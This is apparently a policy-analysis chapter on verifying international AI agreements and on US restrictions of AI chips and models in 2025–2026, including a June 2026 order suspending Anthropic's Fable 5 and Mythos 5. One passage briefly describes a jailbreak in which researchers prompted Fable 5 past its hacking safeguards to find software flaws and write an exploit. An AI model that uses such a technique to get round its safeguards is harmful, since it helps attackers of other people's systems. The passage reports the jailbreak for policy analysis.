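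Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately, if governments let them in, by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine can then answer in its place.

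It is harder to establish what the chips are computing. One method is to keep accounts of chip time. B's 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations. To prove that it has not secretly used 10²⁵ operations to train a model, B would have to account for all but about 8 per cent of the hours. Inspectors could test the accounts by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both governments trust, but the governments would first have to set one up.

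Managed access would work here much as it does in a chemical plant. Suppose that A has evidence against the laboratory's 400 chips but only a suspicion about the other 3,600. Those 3,600 sit in 450 servers, with eight chips in each. If C's army were using 45 of the servers, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The other 430 would stay private. A clean result would weaken A's reason for suspending the 3,600 chips, and nobody would have to rule on whether A had acted in good faith. This assumes that the inspector can recognise military work and that B has no time to move it. A chip's power use alone reveals little about its workload, and Scher and Thiergart expect a determined government to disguise what its chips are doing.

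An inspector would have to know that the model being tested is the one the developer actually uses. A secure section of a chip could run only code that both governments have approved and confirm that the model's files match, without showing the files to either side. If A withdrew a frontier model from B on the ground that it had become too dangerous to share, this might let a third party test the claim without giving B the model. But even a perfectly secure chip would not make the test itself any good, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. They also wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of further development.

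Reports from people with inside knowledge have the best record of exposing violations, and agreements can use this method now. Insiders exposed Biopreparat and the Toshiba sale, and exiles exposed Iran's hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for checking many kinds of claims about AI, including how companies develop models and make chips. An agreement could protect an engineer in A's government who reports that a security claim is false, as well as one in B who reports a diversion.

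Inspection could also cover the government that invokes the exemption. B would want to know what A did with the 4,000 chips after taking them back. It would prove little if A's own developers were using them, because few owners leave good chips idle. But if A's records showed that it had promised the chips to those developers a month before it received the intelligence about the laboratory, B would have much more reason to suspect that the security claim was a pretext.

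## What happened when access to AI chips and models was restricted on security grounds

Most members of arms-control agreements can at least ask for an inspection or a meeting. When the United States restricted its partners' access to AI chips and models in 2025 and 2026, the partners could do little except object. They had gained access through ordinary purchases, voluntary programmes and custom, and no AI agreement appears to have given them a right to it. None of the three restrictions described here seems to have involved a treaty's security exemption, so they show how a government behaves when it does not need such an exemption.

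The chip quotas of 2025 come closest to such a case. GATT forbids most export quotas, so a WTO member subject to a quota could have complained, but none appears to have done so. The United States would presumably have relied on the security exception in Article XXI.

### Chip quotas for allies

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department released a rule known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered advanced AI chips and the *weights* of the most capable closed models, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run a model. The department wanted to stop China and other adversaries from getting chips through third countries or renting them there. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of civilian technology with military uses.

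The department sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of processing performance up to the end of 2027. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832. The quota was therefore worth

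790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The 10,000 chips that A promised B would have used up a fifth of the import quota. Orders below about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota, approved data-centre companies could import more, and a government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its quota.

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group. The other 17 had quotas, including the NATO allies Poland, Portugal and Greece. The department does not appear to have explained why it treated Poland differently from Spain. The quotas also conflicted with the EU's single market, since a German company would have needed American authorisation to equip a large data centre in Poland.

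Two members of the European Commission objected on the day the rule was released. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. Polish ministers lobbied for Poland to be moved into the first group. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule and to comment on it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, so the quotas never limited anyone. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it put in a second tier. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the outcome as a policy of non-enforcement.

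### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some that run power and water systems, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

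At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, after which it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

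Reuters saw a copy of the letter. Its report, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He does not seem to have given the facts behind this concern. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received no specific details and only "verbal evidence" of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a *jailbreak*).

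The evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 denied an enemy very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The administration gives a different account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), in which Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously.

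Lutnick relied on two powers. The 2018 act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The department's own regulations let it tell a company that particular exports need a licence because the goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

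Mayer Brown explains why lawyers doubted that either power allowed the department to do this. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The department had also used rules about China, Russia and a few other countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

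No partner government appears to have been warned. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that American officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The company also says that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, tested it in the weeks before the launch.

### "Trusted partners"

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters that delegations discussed wider access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. One said a trusted partner could be a country or a company. Trump and other leaders separately met the heads of the AI companies at the summit. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, they did not discuss the order at that meeting and reached no conclusion on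 access.

On 26 June Lutnick used the same phrase in a second letter to Anthropic. The letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for the foreign power and water companies. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

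Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He said Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, DW, 2026). The company had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

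Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said the same day that it had also restored Mythos 5, though a day earlier it was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign partners. CNBC reported on 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations that received such models. Constantin notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that CNBC relied on two unnamed people and that the White House called participation voluntary.

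### Legion's lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order came from an American customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It has developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic did not join the case and publicly thanked the administration for working to end the dispute.

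No court appears to have ruled on Legion's challenge. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and American courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to set aside. They can continue if the government could easily repeat the action, and the powers Lutnick reserved would have helped Legion argue that. The 2018 act would have been a harder obstacle. It exempts decisions made under it from the statute that normally lets courts review federal agencies, so a company in Legion's position has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution.

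A foreign hospital or ministry would have had at least as much trouble as Legion, because it would also have had to persuade an American judge that it had standing to sue. Governments that want such orders reviewed therefore cannot count on American courts to do it.

### Britain's testers

AISI receives models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 it said in a letter that it did not have Mythos 5.1, the newest version, and that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States did. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior official. An unnamed British official confirmed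 the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models abroad. This is a plausible security reason, since a government might want to repair its own networks before others learn what a model can do to them. The senior official also justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That sounds more like a claim to see the models first than a fear about Britain. The policy could still fit with AISI's tests of Fable 5 in the spring, if American officials had seen the model earlier.

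Nobody has reported a legal basis for the request. In theory the companies could have refused it, but after the June order they had reason to expect that a refusal might bring a letter from the Commerce Department.

British officials played down the US decision in public while their AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. The next day Narayan confirmed on the record, without naming any terms, that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according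 to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the missing Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. That may be right, but ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Anthropic is not reported to have given a reason.

| | Chip quotas, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | British testing, 2026 |
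|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Keep chips and weights from adversaries | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Secure American systems first |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act | The same act, by letter to one company | None reported |
| Notice | Four months | About 90 minutes | None reported |
| Partners' response | Public objections and lobbying | Talks at the G7 and public complaints | Quiet lobbying |
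| Duration | 120 days, with no quota enforced | 18 days | 17 days between the two press reports |
| Who announced the end | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department and Anthropic | British minister, after a press report |

### Why the restrictions ended

All three restrictions ended within four months, while WTO panels took between 20 and 56 months to report on security cases. This difference supports relying on norms only if the partners' criticism helped end the restrictions.

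Trump inherited the chip quotas from his predecessor, who had issued them in his last week in office. American chipmakers wanted them repealed. In the week of the announcement, Trump was in the Gulf, where his government was arranging large chip sales that the quotas would have limited. The department officially gave harm to relations with second-tier countries as one of its reasons, so foreign objections probably had some influence. It is harder to say whether the objections from Poland and the EU mattered as much as the prospect of sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

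The evidence from June suggests that the controls were lifted mainly because of Anthropic's efforts, not pressure from allied governments. The company's technical staff met officials nearly every day, and all the published conditions for lifting the controls were promises by Anthropic. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. If allied governments had been the main influence, the list of 26 June might have included at least a few foreign hospitals or utilities, or the final letter might have given allies some assurance about any future controls.

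There was also plenty of pressure at home. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order within two days. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic had a commercial motive to settle. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at 965 billion dollars, and investors would not like the government being able to switch off its products. The G7 talks may still have had some effect, since Lutnick took part in them, but these other pressures can explain most of why the standoff ended.

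The British case is the best evidence for partners' influence. A British minister campaigned for AISI, and no American company or politician is known to have done so. Britain also had something to offer, because AISI's staff test American models at British expense and the companies use the results. But the account of successful lobbying comes from the British side, and the government had good reason to claim a victory. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought ministers and technology executives together. Washington may also have been becoming more favourable to safety work in general. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

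### Reasons that no outsider tested

Some, all or none of the three restrictions may have been entirely justified. In June, Anthropic tested the claim that Fable 5 gave hackers an unusual advantage, but it was a party to the dispute. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Neither test could establish how likely foreign military intelligence was to obtain the model, which was the reason given in the letter.

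The four members of Congress asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to restore access. A tribunal might have asked the same questions. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified session and set a deadline of 26 June. There appears to have been no public reply.

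There is reason to suspect abuse. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". RUSI's commentary suggests that the government was making a public example of Anthropic. But the administration also got OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, on the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, even though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon.

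The order's breadth is more open to objection than its motive. A real fear of Chinese or Russian spies would justify checking closely who was using the model, but it hardly justifies cutting off Canadian programmers at a company that makes software for lawyers. A defender could reply that a spy can rent an account in any friendly country, and that nobody could sort the users on a Friday evening. That would excuse the first few days, but not why the government could approve more than 100 American institutions two weeks later and, as far as is known, not one allied ministry.

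No government or company is reported to have received compensation for these restrictions. Spencer Fane advises companies to seek contracts that provide for lower fees after a suspension, help in moving to another model and eventually a right to leave. Such clauses would be a private form of rebalancing. But they would make Anthropic pay for a decision by the Commerce Department, so they would discourage the department from restricting access only to the extent that Anthropic's complaints do.

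### The four conditions for restraint in AI

Of the four conditions that came out of the repeated game, sharing compute and models meets the first, repeated dealings, better than the others.

**Repeated dealings** are common, because developers release new models every few months and governments deal with each other over each one. If a partner can respond after every release instead of once a year, punishment comes sooner. In the earlier example, the supplier's weight on the future of 0.76 per year is equivalent to about 0.93 per quarter, which is enough for restraint in three of the four cases in the table instead of one.

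Fast ageing also has a bad side for partners. Suppose that a model stays ahead of its rivals for twelve weeks. Losing it for 18 days then costs

18 / 84 ≈ 21 per cent

of that lead. Legion made a similar point in its lawsuit when it argued that it could never recover the ground it lost during a suspension. Testing before release is more fragile still. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. If AISI had not tested them by then, the reversal in October came too late for those three, whatever it did for the next ones.

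Because models become outdated quickly, the early end of a restriction is also weaker evidence of restraint. Once competitors have caught up, a supplier loses little by lifting a restriction, so some restrictions would end in a few months even without a norm. This does not explain why the June restriction ended after only 18 days, but a government that wanted to look restrained could withhold each new model during its most valuable weeks and then release it.

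**Visibility** varied. Everybody noticed when two models stopped working in June. The September request became public only because somebody told Politico, and a partner that receives each model a few weeks late may never find out why. The list of approved institutions was in an annex to the June letter, which was private. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before other partners see them. Officials set the threshold for which models qualify, and because it is classified, a foreign government cannot check whether they have applied it.

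Secrecy is legitimate when a capability is dangerous, since publishing exactly what a model can do to a power grid would help an attacker. But a partner that cannot see the threat assessment has to judge the supplier by its later behavior, and the June order gave partners conflicting evidence. The government called the risk grave enough to cut off access worldwide at 90 minutes' notice, then lifted the controls after the company improved a filter.

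The biggest difference between AI and ordinary trade is in retaliation. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to a competing American model, but the US government can restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all at once, so a partner that fears an export order effectively has one supplier.

Partners have some leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. The United States also wants foreign sites, electricity and customers. This leverage may deter a long embargo better than a short hold on a model. A government that cut off lithography machines because it lost access to a chatbot for two weeks would harm itself more than the original restriction did, and other allies would be unlikely to welcome the move.

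The more realistic response is to move away from American models gradually. In June, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch", and RUSI describes EU plans for home-grown AI tools and a British industrial coalition that wants to build a sovereign frontier model. RUSI also expects more countries to rely on *open-weight* models, whose weights anybody can download, and many of the most popular of these are Chinese. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. This threat should worry American officials, because their companies would lose customers and a rival would benefit. But it works slowly, because a sovereign model takes years to build and its sponsors need American models in the meantime.

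**Agreement on abuse** is the weakest of the four. In June the government and the company could not agree on whether the Amazon report described a danger or routine defensive work. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A partner could check a security claim against that score. No foreign government is reported to be helping with the draft.

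Scoring the Amazon technique on a scale would not settle whether the model should stay online. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique would score very low for added capability, because older models could do the same. It might score high for ease of discovery, since it "essentially consists of asking the model" to read some code and fix the flaws, as Anthropic described it in June. An official who worried more about the next technique someone might find than about this one could accept both scores and still want the model offline.
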